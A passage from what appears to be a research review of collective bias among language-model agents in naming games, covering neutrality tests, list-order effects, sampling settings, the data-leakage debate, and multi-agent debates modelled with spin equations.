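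A later event can also decide the outcome. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50 Gemma agents and later removed them. The group kept that opinion after they were gone. In a similar test with renewable energy, even 225 agents with a fixed opinion had no lasting effect.

Their results on capability appear to conflict with the song experiment. Within three families of models, the larger model tended to follow the majority more strongly, although the difference was large only for Qwen2.5. The results may differ because their agents had little information besides other agents' opinions, and the researchers had switched off or minimised the models' reasoning. In the song experiment, agents could judge the lyrics, and the reasoning models had more opportunity to reason. Size alone did not prevent divergence in that experiment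 either, since Gemma 3 27B diverged more than any other model under weak influence.

### How bias and accident combine

When people respond to each other's choices, the feedback can amplify a consistent advantage as well as a lucky start, so the outcome is not always unpredictable. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) analyses a music market like the Music Lab's and finds that it becomes predictable if the site lists songs by quality instead of popularity. Social influence then helps the best songs become hits.

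In a naming game, the agents' policy determines which outcomes are stable, and early events can affect which one the group reaches only if there is more than one. Flint and colleagues calculate that consensus on either word is stable in 32 of their 44 combinations of model and word pair, so early events could in principle determine which word wins. In eight others, consensus on only one word is stable, and a large group will abandon the other word even if every agent starts with it. The remaining four are borderline cases or have no stable consensus.

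In the original experiments, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 groups all settled on M when they started with empty memories. When the researchers started them on Q instead, only the Llama-3 groups stayed there. A different history could therefore have changed the outcome for Llama-3, but early accidents never did so in 40 runs from empty memories.

Even when two outcomes are stable, early accidents matter only if they can push the group from one basin of attraction into the other. With Llama-3.1, consensus on either "short" or "tall" is stable, yet even groups of two settled on the same word in every run. With QwQ-32B, consensus on either "Black" or "White" is also stable, but the weak word could still win in groups of thousands. Starting with empty memories must put the QwQ-32B groups much closer to the boundary between the two basins, where a few chance encounters can decide the outcome.

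## Could the prompt or the measurement produce the effect?

Flaws in the prompt or the measurements probably did not create the strongest collective biases, but they could have made single agents look more neutral than they were or pushed groups towards one name for reasons unrelated to the game.

The label-swapping argument shows that if agents treat Q and M alike, a flaw in the experiment can make groups favour M only if it affects the two names differently. A feature that applies equally to both names, such as the rewards or the memory length, can only bring out, enlarge or shrink a difference in how the model already responds to them.

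### How neutral is a neutral agent?

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested agents for neutrality at the 5% level, but this test can miss a small preference. With 10,000 answers, the standard error of the measured share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or 0.5 percentage points. An agent whose true share of M answers is 50.5% would pass the test about five times out of six. Llama-3.1's measured share of 50.8% is compatible with a true share between 49.8% and 51.8%.

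Whether a model counts as unbiased also depends on how many answers the researchers collect. Llama-3 passed the test with 5,000 answers, 48.7% of them M. With the same percentage in 10,000 answers, it would have failed (p = 0.01) and counted as biased towards Q, which would have made it even more surprising that all its groups settled on M.

For the random strings, the researchers instead required a Jensen-Shannon distance of less than 0.005 from an even split. For probabilities p and q with average m, the distance is:

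JS = √[½ Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)]

If an agent picks one name with probability ½ + ε and q is the even split, the distance between its choices and q is approximately ε/√2 for small ε, using natural logarithms. A cut-off of 0.005 then gives ε = 0.0071, which allows a preference of up to 50.7%. The paper does not state the base of its logarithms, but base 2 would only lower this limit to 50.6%. The square root matters much more, because without it the same cut-off would allow a preference of about 60%.

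Flint and colleagues apply the same cut-off to probabilities calculated from the model's scores. This removes sampling error, but "neutral" still means only that a preference is below the chosen cut-off.

By Tanaka's formula, even a lasting preference of 50.6% would lead the preferred label to win about 95% of games in a group of 24, if hearing a label moved the listener a fifth of the way towards it. Real agents probably move further, which would weaken the effect, but the neutrality tests still cannot rule out amplification on their own.

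### List order can hide a preference

Language models often favour an option because of its place in a list. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked five small open models which of two first names fitted a sentence better. The odds of choosing the name shown first ranged from 2.5:1 for a Llama model to 22:1 for Phi-3.5 mini. If M had always come first in the naming game, this kind of preference could have produced a collective bias by itself.

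Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list of names at every turn and conclude that its order cannot explain the groups' preferences. They are right about a direct effect, because a habit of picking the first name favors Q as often as M when the order is random.

However, shuffling can make an agent look neutral when it is not. An agent that always picks the first name will choose M half the time, whichever name it would otherwise prefer. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found this problem in data from an experiment in which models chose between two descriptions of the same item. Each pair appeared in both orders, so choices based on position pulled the overall result towards 50%. Excluding the items where position decided the choice changed the measured preference by an average of 14.5 percentage points, and by as much as 42.

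A strong position habit could hide a model's preference for one name in a naming-game test. Suppose a model's score for M is 0.2 higher than its score for Q, at a temperature of 1. If the order of the names has no effect, the model picks M 55% of the time, and 10,000 answers would easily reveal that preference. Now suppose that being first raises a name's score by 5 relative to the other. The model then picks M 99.5% of the time when M comes first and 0.8% when Q does. The average is 50.1%, so the model would almost always appear neutral.

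Some current models have position habits this strong even when they have no reason to prefer either option. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the version with symmetrical prizes, neither letter is the better choice. Playing as the matcher, three open models that reasoned before answering each picked the first-listed letter in at least 1,432 of 1,440 replies. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 348 to 355 of 360. The models' overall shares for each letter were close to 50% only because Foster had balanced the order in which the letters were listed.

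Other studies find much weaker position biases. In *PerSo* (2026), models chose between two people who were trying to persuade someone, and 12 of 15 models picked the first between 45% and 58% of the time. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answer in each of four positions in multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 3.6 points when it answered directly, compared with 15.3 points for a small Qwen model. Models that reason at length were almost unaffected.

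These results are compatible if position mainly serves as a tie-breaker. Reasoning can identify the right answer to a factual question, but it gives an agent with an empty memory in a naming game no basis for preferring one letter to another. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, likewise found that position mattered most when two options were close in value.

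Longer lists may make the problem worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models increasingly favoured early positions as the number of options grew. However, its lists had up to 160 items, while the main naming-game experiment used ten letters.

The published Q and M counts combine both list orders, so readers can't tell from them whether a strong position habit hid a preference for M in the original study. If it did, even Llama-3's slight lean towards Q would be weaker evidence against amplification than it seems. Researchers could check for a hidden preference by repeating the empty-memory test and reporting the two orders separately. A neutral agent should pick M as often when M comes first as it picks Q when Q comes first.

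### Were there enough groups?

For Claude's split of 26 groups to 14, an exact binomial test gives this p-value:

p = 2 × Σₖ₌₂₆⁴⁰ C(40, k) / 2⁴⁰ = 0.08

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k groups end on M, and the factor of 2 allows for a majority of either letter. For Llama-3 with F and J, p is 0.27, so neither result shows a collective bias on its own. The splits of 36 to 4 and 40 to 0 would still be convincing even if the researchers had tried hundreds of other pairs.

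The two weaker results do not rule out a bias either. Claude's true rate of agreement on M could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 79%. If it were 65%, an experiment with 40 groups would miss the bias more than half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 85 groups.

The ten-letter results are harder to judge because, without any bias, each letter would win only a tenth of the runs on average, or two of the 20 Llama-2 runs. By chance alone, at least one of the ten letters would win five or more of 20 runs in over a third of such experiments. A letter would need about seven wins to stand out clearly. The case for collective bias therefore depends much more on the two-name experiments and the later simulations.

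### What the prompt tells the agent

Groups of Llama-3 agents still showed a collective bias when Flint Ashery and colleagues rewrote the prompt and used random strings as names. Running the same pair of strings with every prompt would be useful, since new wording could change which name the group favors without removing the bias.

The rewritten prompts also kept the original story of a repeated game between two players. When Flint Ashery and colleagues later asked models how many opponents they were facing, every model answered one, although an agent's partner usually changes from round to round.

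This misunderstanding could affect how an agent responds to mismatches. Suppose two fixed partners choose Q and M, and both switch. They then choose M and Q, so they fail again, and they will keep failing as long as both switch. The record "QM, MQ" looks like this deadlock to an agent that believes it has one partner. One way out is to settle on whichever name seems more natural.

Llama-3.1's preference for M was strongest after this kind of record, so the story in the prompt may have led it to use M as a tie-breaker. Researchers could test this conjecture by telling agents that they will meet a new partner each round and measuring their responses to the same records. The story cannot explain why the model would favor M over the other letter, because the prompt describes both letters the same way.

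Flint and colleagues cast the model as an outside adviser to avoid triggering safety training or ideas about the model's own identity. This framing may weaken the influence of past rounds. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) gave eight models a history of moral or immoral acts before asking them to make a choice. In four of them, the history had less effect when it belonged to another named person. That task is very different from a naming game, but the result suggests that addressing the model as the player could change the size of a collective bias.

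The comprehension questions address only part of this problem. In the later study, Flint and colleagues asked each model the questions with 100 randomly generated memories. The models did worst at counting how often a player had chosen an option. If a model miscounts M differently from Q, the errors could favour one name, so it would help to report them separately for each name. An agent can also understand every rule and still prefer M when its record is ambiguous.

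The effect of deliberate reasoning remains largely untested, because the agents had to answer before giving their reasons. Foster's results suggest that reasoning would not necessarily make agents more even-handed. In the symmetrical game, Qwen3.8 picked the first letter about 86% of the time at a base prize of $100 when it answered immediately, and over 99% of the time across all prizes when it reasoned first.

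### How a record changes a model's answers

A model may change its choices because it sees earlier answers, even without a partner. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question 30 times, either in separate conversations or in one conversation where the model could see its previous answers. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o picked 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations, but it picked each digit about equally often when it could see its previous answers.

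The effect depended on the kind of question. When asked to choose randomly among four options, GPT-4o gave its favourite answer 77% of the time in separate conversations and 29% of the time in a single one. For questions about its preferences, the share fell only from 89% to 68%. A record of earlier answers can therefore weaken a model's habit without removing a preference it is asked to express.

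Foster found a similar tendency when he told models to choose between two letters with equal probability and showed them their previous choices. Five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, which is far too regular to be random. Each letter's overall share was close to 50%, but anyone who saw the last choice could usually predict the next one.

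Records can also strengthen a bias. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, describes evidence that a slight gender bias in an early answer can grow as a conversation continues.

In these experiments, unlike in a naming game, the models had no partner to match and saw only their own answers or a conversation with a user. Llama-3.1 nearly always repeats a name that has just matched, so it is clearly not balancing its choices. But the experiments confirm that a model's first answer poorly predicts what it will do when shown a record. They also suggest a control in which agents see the same records, but the prompt presents them as a list of random draws. If M still has an advantage, the cause is more likely to be a general response to the letters than an attempt to coordinate.

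### Sampling settings and compression

In a single prompt, the temperature cannot change which name is more likely. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, so a 52% chance becomes 54%. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 would reduce Llama-3.1's 84.8% chance of picking M after "MQ, QM" to about 70%, if we treat the figure as coming from a single prompt.

Temperature has a less simple effect across a whole game because it changes some responses more than others. By the same calculation, Llama-3.1's average chance of picking M on its second turn falls from 48.7% to 46%. A different temperature could therefore change which name a group settles on, even though it never reverses the preference in a single prompt. Flint and colleagues report that the phenomena they studied persisted at other temperatures, so collective bias in general does not depend on a temperature of 0.5.

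The original study also used top-k sampling with k = 10, so the model could choose only from its ten most likely tokens. This hardly matters with two letters, but with all 26 letters of the alphabet, at least 16 could not be chosen on any given turn. Even in the ten-letter game, any other token among the top ten would have excluded a letter. Top-k sampling can exclude a letter that is only slightly less likely than the others, but it cannot make a less likely letter overtake a more likely one in the same prompt.

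Compression could have a more direct effect. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran Llama-2 in a 4-bit version, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. The later study did the same with all three of its open models. Rounding the weights can change the scores of two names, and at a temperature of 0.5, a change of 0.02 in the gap between them is enough to turn an even split into 51:49. Every agent has the same rounding, so the change would push them all in the same direction.

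Compression probably isn't the main cause. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 showed the strongest biases in the original study, and the researchers accessed both through a hosted service instead of running the 4-bit version. But compression could matter when two names are almost tied, so a result from a compressed model may not hold for the full version.

The handling of invalid answers could also favour one name. When a reply does not fit the required format, Flint and colleagues discard it and ask again. If a model tends to refuse or add a warning when it would otherwise answer "gay", for example, discarding those replies would make "straight" more common among the answers that remain. The policy tables also exclude other answers, because they compare only the scores of the two permitted words. The close match that Flint and colleagues found between the tables and the generated replies therefore cannot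 rule out this problem. Reporting how often each model gave an invalid answer would help show how much this matters.

### Choosing the words

Flint and colleagues took their word pairs from CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of stereotypes, so their survey cannot show how common collective bias is among ordinary words. Choosing such pairs could make biases look more frequent or larger than usual. But it could not determine which word a group prefers, because the benchmark was not built from the outcomes of naming games.

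The random strings have the opposite problem, because the researchers kept only pairs that looked neutral when the model's memory was empty. A model's preference between two strings may vary with the surrounding text, so a pair can pass this screening because the preference happens to be near zero in that one prompt. There is no reason to expect the preference to stay near zero once the memory contains a record.

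Screening therefore favours pairs that show a contrast between neutral agents and biased groups. The contrast is real for those pairs, but it may be less common among name pairs in general. To find out how common it is, researchers could draw a few hundred pairs at random, keep all of them, and measure the empty-memory preference and the group outcome for each.

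## Are the models only repeating what they know about coordination games?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about coordination games, which may help explain why groups of them converge on a name, but not why they converge on M instead of Q, because the theory of these games doesn't favour one letter over another.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections to the original study. The first is that the simulation code makes agents repeat a name after a match, so their agreement is trivial. The second is data leakage, which occurs when researchers test a model on material from its training data. A model trained on descriptions of how such games end may only be reproducing the known result.

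### Does the code force agents to agree?

In the minimal naming game, when two agents match on a word, they delete all the others from their lists. Barrie and Törnberg write that the original study's code contains this rule, citing a line in NG_module.py. An agent with only one word left has to repeat it, so Barrie and Törnberg see nothing remarkable in the model choosing it again.

The cited file, NG_module.py, seems to belong to a different simulation. The README in *AI-norms*, Barrie's copy of the code repository, describes it as a script that generates data from the theoretical naming game, which involves no language models. The language-model agents run through a separate script, run_API.py.

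The published method gives the agents no word lists. Each prompt offers every name in the pool and shows the last few rounds, including any failures before a match. The agents' choices also contradict a rule that deletes all other names after a match. Such a rule would make switching impossible, but Llama-3.1 did not always repeat a name that had just matched, and its untuned version often switched.

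Surprisingly, Flint Ashery and colleagues did not point this out in their reply. They defended the update rule as a standard part of naming games and wrote that they had implemented it, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the method. Their better argument is that a match settles the name for only one pair. Both agents then meet new partners, who may have matched on a different name, so repeating a successful name can make it harder for the whole group to agree.

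Even a real deletion rule does not guarantee quick agreement. De Nobili and colleagues built one into their game, in which a language model decides whether the listener accepts a word. At the lowest temperature, groups of 150 agents based on Microsoft's Phi-3 were still using about seven words after 90,000 interactions. The model accepted words already on the listener's list only about 75% of the time, so many deletions never happened.

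In any case, a deletion rule treats Q and M alike, so by the label-swapping argument it cannot make groups favour M.

### What the models know

To test for data leakage, Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules from the original prompt, without any history of play. They asked the models whether the setup resembled a known model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". Each model answered ten times. GPT-4.1 classified the 140 answers and picked out a passage to justify each classification. Barrie and Törnberg then checked the results by hand.

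Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted that the game would converge. In Barrie and Törnberg's printed example, GPT-4.1 does not use the term "naming game", but it predicts that the players will stick with their first successful choice.

The questions were somewhat leading. The first question hints that there is a theory to recognise, and the last assumes that the game converges. Agents in the experiment received neither hint. Only two of the 14 models were close matches for any of the original four, namely Llama-3 and a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama-3.1, which provides much of the evidence on how the bias arises, was not among the 14.

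Still, the models can probably recognise the game, and newer ones recognise experiments more often. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports a test in which six recent models read the instructions from hundreds of published simulations. They identified the simulation's purpose in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older models in a smaller pilot.

Disguising a coordination game may not stop models from recognising it. Barrie and Törnberg doubted that unusual symbols would hide the game's structure, and later evidence supports them. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models often recognised familiar games such as tic-tac-toe from reworded rules. They also played about equally well with the original and reworded rules, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were reasoning about the position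 instead of recalling moves.

A model can also recognise an experiment without knowing its result. *Machine Spirits* (2026) describes a test that used the instructions from a well-known experiment on price bubbles. Models including o3 and GPT-4.1 correctly named the original paper and its authors, but none knew how high the bubble had risen. They generally guessed a peak of 100 to 300, while the actual peak was close to 1,000.

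### Do the answers explain the group's agreement?

Flint Ashery and colleagues noticed that the models' answers described two players, not a group. They confirmed this by later asking eight models about the number of opponents, five times each.

The strategy that the models recommend works for a pair but can divide a group. Suppose agents 1 and 2 match on Q while agents 3 and 4 match on M. If all four keep their first successful choice, they will never agree, however often they change partners. The groups in the experiment did agree, so their agents cannot have followed this strategy rigidly.

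The argument is sound, but it does not rule out a more flexible learned strategy, because Barrie and Törnberg did not ask what to do after a failure. A model might have learned to keep a name after a match and switch after a mismatch. Llama-3.1 plays in a similar way, and this strategy, with occasional departures, lets a group agree.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that the models can't be relying on prior knowledge, since most research on naming games concerns large populations. This argument is less convincing because textbooks often present coordination games with two players, and GPT-4.1 compared the setup to one of these, the Battle of the Sexes. The models could be using knowledge of such games without using any research on naming games.

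They also argue that a committed minority could not have converted the other agents if those agents had been following a script towards a fixed name. That rules out a fixed script, but an agent that understands coordination games should also switch to another name when enough of its partners use it.

The result for Llama-3 is harder to explain as good play. A single committed agent converted a group of 48 from Q to M. The agents remembered three rounds, so at first only about 6% of them would have had a round with the committed agent in memory. An agent that picked the name its partners had used most often would nearly always have stayed with Q. Simple copying could have spread M, but it would not explain why M was harder to replace than Q.

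Nor did the Llama-3.1 groups that abandoned Q unaided follow the models' own advice, which was to repeat a successful choice.

The disagreement is partly about the word "emergent". Flint Ashery and colleagues use it to mean group-wide coordination that arises from local interactions without central direction. A group can meet that definition even if its members have read about coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg themselves point out that economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in such games, so a similar kind of leakage can affect people.

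### A test with altered games

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested the leakage explanation on 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The study included a naming game with 24 agents, ten names and a five-round memory. If agents were acting out a known result, models that recognised the game might behave differently from those that did not. Bin Tareaf found that recognition predicted none of the behaviour measured.

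Ten of the 12 models usually formed a convention. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller relative of the model in the original study, never formed one under the standard prompt, so whatever it had learned about coordination games was not enough to produce agreement there. It always formed one when the prompt gave its agents a self-interested personality.

At first, Bin Tareaf thought the other models were retrieving a convention instead of negotiating one. Six of them agreed within 50 interactions, the earliest the program could detect agreement. In the five with full records available, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first 20 interactions. But every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the program replaced unreadable answers with the first name.

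Bin Tareaf then shuffled the list of names separately for each agent and replaced unreadable answers with random names. The five models still agreed on the same name, but they now needed 75 to 129 interactions, compared with about 2,076 typically needed in the minimal naming game. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents share a preference for certain names, and that they do negotiate when list order no longer gives them an easy answer.

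This is a useful warning about list order, but it does not test collective bias among neutral agents. Agents that agree this quickly probably favoured the winning name from the start, just as single Llama-3 agents favoured "A". The shuffled version also had only three runs per model.

In another version, Bin Tareaf rewarded agents for choosing different names. An agent that followed the rewards would avoid the name it expected its partner to choose, but Bin Tareaf reports that the new reward did not reverse the tendency to form conventions. The agents may have been repeating what they knew about coordination games, but a strong shared preference for one name could also explain the result.

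Signs of remembered results were clearer in the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. People often reject offers below about a third, even though they then get nothing. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a player who rejected an offer got 40 points, which made any lower offer worth rejecting. Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, rejected offers of 10 to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which got it fewer points than rejecting them would have. Its cut-off was close to the human one.

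Flint Ashery and colleagues avoided the ultimatum game because models might repeat what their training data contained about it. In informal tests in early 2024, most models' responses attributed their choices in that game to existing research. A naming game gives models less to repeat, because agreement on any name is an equally good outcome.

### Why M and not Q?

Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that models retrieve the textbook solutions to well-known games instead of working them out. But for the game with Q and M, a textbook would list two equally good solutions, everyone choosing Q and everyone choosing M. Retrieving both would not explain a preference for M.

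People in coordination games often look for a focal point, an option that stands out enough for others to pick it too. The bias may arise because the models learned to do the same and find M more prominent than Q. But agents need a focal point most when they have no history to go on, and in that situation the models chose the two letters about equally often. For this to explain the bias, the models would have to look for a focal point mainly after receiving conflicting evidence, such as two mismatches.

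Barrie and Törnberg mention bias only briefly, when describing the original study's precautions against a built-in preference for one name. As Flint Ashery and colleagues reply, those precautions concern individual bias, so the critique leaves collective bias largely unexplained.

In an abstract posted in May 2025, Barrie and Törnberg make the stronger claim that data leakage explains the results better and that models "simply reproduce conventions" from their training. This conflicts with their title, which calls the two explanations observationally equivalent. Equivalent explanations predict the same observations, so those observations cannot favour either one. Models also cannot literally reproduce conventions from training for meaningless random strings such as hsa1P6.

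Still, the preference for M almost certainly comes from training, which starts with random weights and turns them into the ones that determine how the model responds to the letters. Since the preference lies in those responses, a model could have learned to favour M after certain records without ever having read about a group that agreed on M.

Interaction then determines how often agents encounter those records and whether their preference spreads. It can also change which option wins, as it did with "she" and "he" in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. GPT-4o could not have been recalling the right result for each network, because the simulations used only its responses to individual records. Collective bias therefore comes from both training and interaction.

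The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it is difficult to tell whether a pattern emerges from interaction or is behaviour that models retrieve from training. In a naming game, researchers can at least separate the two by simulating groups from a policy table.

### What evidence would decide the matter?

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that could not be in any model's training data. This would show whether groups can coordinate without already knowing the game, but not where a preference for M comes from, because a model's associations with the letters would carry over to any new game.

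Controlling the training data could answer both questions. Researchers could train a small model on text that never discusses coordination games and see whether groups of its copies still agree. To find the source of the preference for a letter, they could train two models from the same starting weights, swapping Q and M throughout the second model's training text. If the groups' preferred letter also swapped, the text would be the source. If it stayed the same, the starting weights would be a more likely cause. Nobody appears to have tried either experiment with a naming game.

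Barrie and Törnberg also suggest measuring the probability a model assigns to the prompt, which tends to be higher for text that resembles its training data. This could reveal whether the model was trained on similar wording, but not whether that training affects its choices.

Looking inside the model could provide more direct evidence. Barrie and Törnberg mention sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) used them to change how agents chose between a safe reward and a gamble. Researchers could use a similar method to suppress any features that represent "coordination game" in a naming-game agent. If groups then stopped agreeing, knowledge of the game would be part of the explanation. The preference for M would not depend on that knowledge if groups still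 agreed and still favoured M.

Researchers can also measure and alter what a model expects its opponent to do. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) shifted these internal expectations in repeated games without changing the prompt. In about 70% of trials, the model's choices moved toward those that suited the new expectation.

The same method could help explain Llama-3.1's uneven response to two mismatches. Researchers could compare what the model predicts its partner will choose after the record "MQ, QM" and after its mirror image, "QM, MQ". If it predicts M after one record more strongly than it predicts Q after the other, the bias lies in its predictions. If its predictions are symmetrical but its choices are not, the bias must enter when it uses a prediction to choose a letter.

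## Does the effect appear in other tasks, in networks and in mixed groups?

Interaction makes groups more one-sided in several tasks besides the naming game. In most of them, however, single agents already prefer one option, so the group amplifies an individual bias instead of creating a new one. Simulated naming games on networks do show biases that single agents lack, and the winning name is usually the same as in a well-mixed population. In groups that combine different models, the strongest model's name tends to win.

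### Debates among identical agents

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question independently, read each other's answers and then revise their own. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, ran seven rounds of debate on each of two practical tasks.

In the investment task, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each proposed a portfolio worth $10,000, and Okawa measured how much of it went into US assets. In the judging task, six identical agents chose the better answer in each of 148 pairs, which each had one answer by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4. The judges were either all GPT-3.5 or all GPT-4, so they could favour their own model's work.

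At a temperature of 0.1, small leanings in the first round became a biased consensus within one or two rounds. The investors converged on US assets, and the GPT-3.5 judges converged on answers by GPT-3.5. Initial leanings had much less effect at temperatures of 0.8 and 1.4.

The judges also agreed less with human raters when the temperature was low, so the consensus made them less accurate. The investors' returns were lower too, but Okawa measured them over only about five weeks, which is too short to tell a good portfolio from a bad one.

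These agents start with a preference, so the debates show that interaction can amplify a bias, but they do not test whether neutral agents can develop one by interacting. The models are also old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out before 2024, and GPT-4.1 Nano came out in April 2025.

### When does a small leaning take over?

Okawa explains the results with a spin model, which physicists first developed for magnets. Each agent chooses between two options, written as +1 and −1, and the group's average choice changes from round to round:

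m(t+1) = tanh[β(J m(t) + h)]

- m(t) is the average choice in round t. It is 1 if everyone chooses +1, −1 if everyone chooses −1, and 0 if the group is evenly split.
- J measures how strongly agents follow each other.
- h measures the agents' own leaning towards +1.
- β measures how little noise there is in their choices. Okawa sets it to 1/T, where T is the temperature.
- tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the average between −1 and 1.

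With J set to 1, this is the curve that De Marzo and colleagues fitted.

Suppose βh is 0.01, so an agent that sees an even split chooses +1 with a probability of 50.5%. If βJ is 0.5, the average settles near 0.02, so 51% of agents choose +1. If βJ is 1.5, it settles near 0.86, and 93% choose +1.

The outcomes differ so much because, near an even split, each round multiplies the group's lead by about βJ and then adds 0.01. A lead fades if βJ is below 1 and grows if above 1. Near this threshold, a slight drop in temperature can turn a mild leaning into a consensus. The change is sharp only in very large groups, since random variation blurs it in groups of ten.

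De Marzo and colleagues found that a group can also get stuck on the option its members lean against. When βJ is 1.5, the group's average settles near −0.85 if it starts below about −0.02. In a group of ten, a first-round split of six to four against the favoured option gives an average of −0.2, well below that threshold. With a preference of 50.5%, the first round produces a majority for the favoured option 39% of the time and a majority against it 36% of the time. A small group can therefore amplify a chance majority as well as its members' preference, and when the preference is this weak, chance matters far more.

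The equation also suggests why the debates settled so quickly. With βJ at 1.5, a group that starts evenly split would reach an average of only about 0.3 after seven steps. If the temperature is halved, which doubles both βJ and βh, a group of ten that happens to start split seven to three goes from an average of 0.4 to 0.84 in one step and 0.99 in two.

### Testing the equation

In a more controlled test, Okawa had agents choose between the letters O and I, or decide whether Jane or John should do a task such as coordinating a security team. The tests covered 11 models from the GPT-4.1, Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen families, nearly all released in 2024 or 2025. Okawa could strengthen or weaken the agents' leaning by adding a fixed amount to the score of one answer.

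At low temperatures, even weak leanings led to almost complete agreement. Higher temperatures prevented this, and so did showing each agent fewer of the others' answers. Both results fit the equation.

However, a low temperature makes agents more alike even if they never interact. An agent that picks O 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 would pick it 88% of the time at 0.1. When Okawa fitted the equation to the debates about Jane and John, the conformity value was negative for the GPT models, as if agents tended to move away from the majority. The agents' own leanings, amplified by the low temperature, may therefore explain much of their agreement.

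Okawa also measures agreement mostly by the absolute value of the group's average, so a group that agrees on O counts the same as one that agrees on I. If some runs end on O and others on I, the cause may be path dependence, though Okawa calls either outcome a biased consensus.

### Mixing agents in a debate

Debates were less one-sided when the agents were different models. Okawa compared groups of three identical agents with groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3, all at a temperature of 1.2. As the added leaning varied, the average final choice ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the identical groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed groups. These are averages over 20 runs, so the smaller range could mean either that the mixed groups agreed less or that they agreed on different options in different runs.

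A variant of the equation shows how differences between agents can prevent a small majority from growing into a consensus. If βJ is 1.5 and every agent is neutral, a small lead grows by about 50% in each round. If instead half the agents lean towards +1 with βh = 1 and the other half lean equally strongly towards −1, they react less to a small majority than neutral agents do. Each round then multiplies the lead by only 0.63, and the group returns to an even split.

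In Okawa's tests, groups that ran the same model at several temperatures were also less biased and performed better than groups in which all agents had the same temperature. The mixed groups were six investors with temperatures between 1.4 and 1.6 and ten judges with temperatures between 1.3 and 1.7.

### Are agents following each other or the same preference?

Copies of a model may agree because they influenced each other or because they were already biased toward the same answer. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) separates these causes by placing agents on a square grid of up to 35 by 35. Each agent held the answer "yes" or "no". On its turn, an agent received a prompt listing its four neighbours' answers and had to say which answer it would like to have.

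De Nobili then checked how an agent's choice varied with its neighbours' answers. If one answer counts as +1 and the other as −1, the four neighbours' answers add up to a number k between −4 and 4. The fitted equation gives the logarithm of the odds that the agent chooses +1:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = 2(h + Jk)

Here h measures the agent's preference when its neighbours are evenly divided, and J measures how much each neighbour affects it. This is the debate equation in another form, with the effect of temperature included in h and J.

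The three models were Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B, which are small and date from 2025 or earlier. In all three, the model's own preference (h) outweighed the influence of each neighbour (J). Llama was the most responsive to its neighbours, with h at about 2.8 and J at about 0.35 at the lowest temperature. Four neighbours that all gave the other answer would have a combined influence of 4J, or about 1.4, which is half of h, so a Llama agent would still give its preferred answer about 94% of the time.

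Phi-4-mini agents hardly responded to their neighbours at any temperature, yet the fluctuations in their groups grew with grid size at almost exactly the rate physicists expect from interacting magnets. De Nobili considers this a coincidence, caused by the model's preference fading quickly as the temperature rises. A group-level pattern can therefore look like the result of interaction even when the agents barely affect each other.

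As a further check, De Nobili swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" in half of the runs. Groups of Llama and Phi agents then produced nearly mirror-image results, as expected if the agents were responding to the words themselves. Groups of Mistral agents were much more one-sided before the swap than after it. De Nobili attributes this difference to a strong preference for one word, but a preference alone should also produce a mirror image. The swap may also have changed the order of the words in the prompt, or the few runs may not have been representative.

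These results do not directly apply to the naming game. The agents on the grid had no memory and earned nothing for matching, and the prompt asked what they would like, which invites them to express a preference. The "preference" in the equation, h, is also different from an individual bias. For example, if we fitted such an equation to Llama-3.1's choices after two mismatches, its lean towards M would appear in h.

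### Conversations between two agents

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated the agents' influence on each other from the model's own preferences in longer conversations. Two copies of a model discussed one of 12 statements, such as "Pizza is better than sushi", for five rounds. The researchers assigned each agent an opinion between −2 (strongly disagree) and 2 (strongly agree). After each round they asked both agents for their current opinions, but did not keep the question in the agents' memories.

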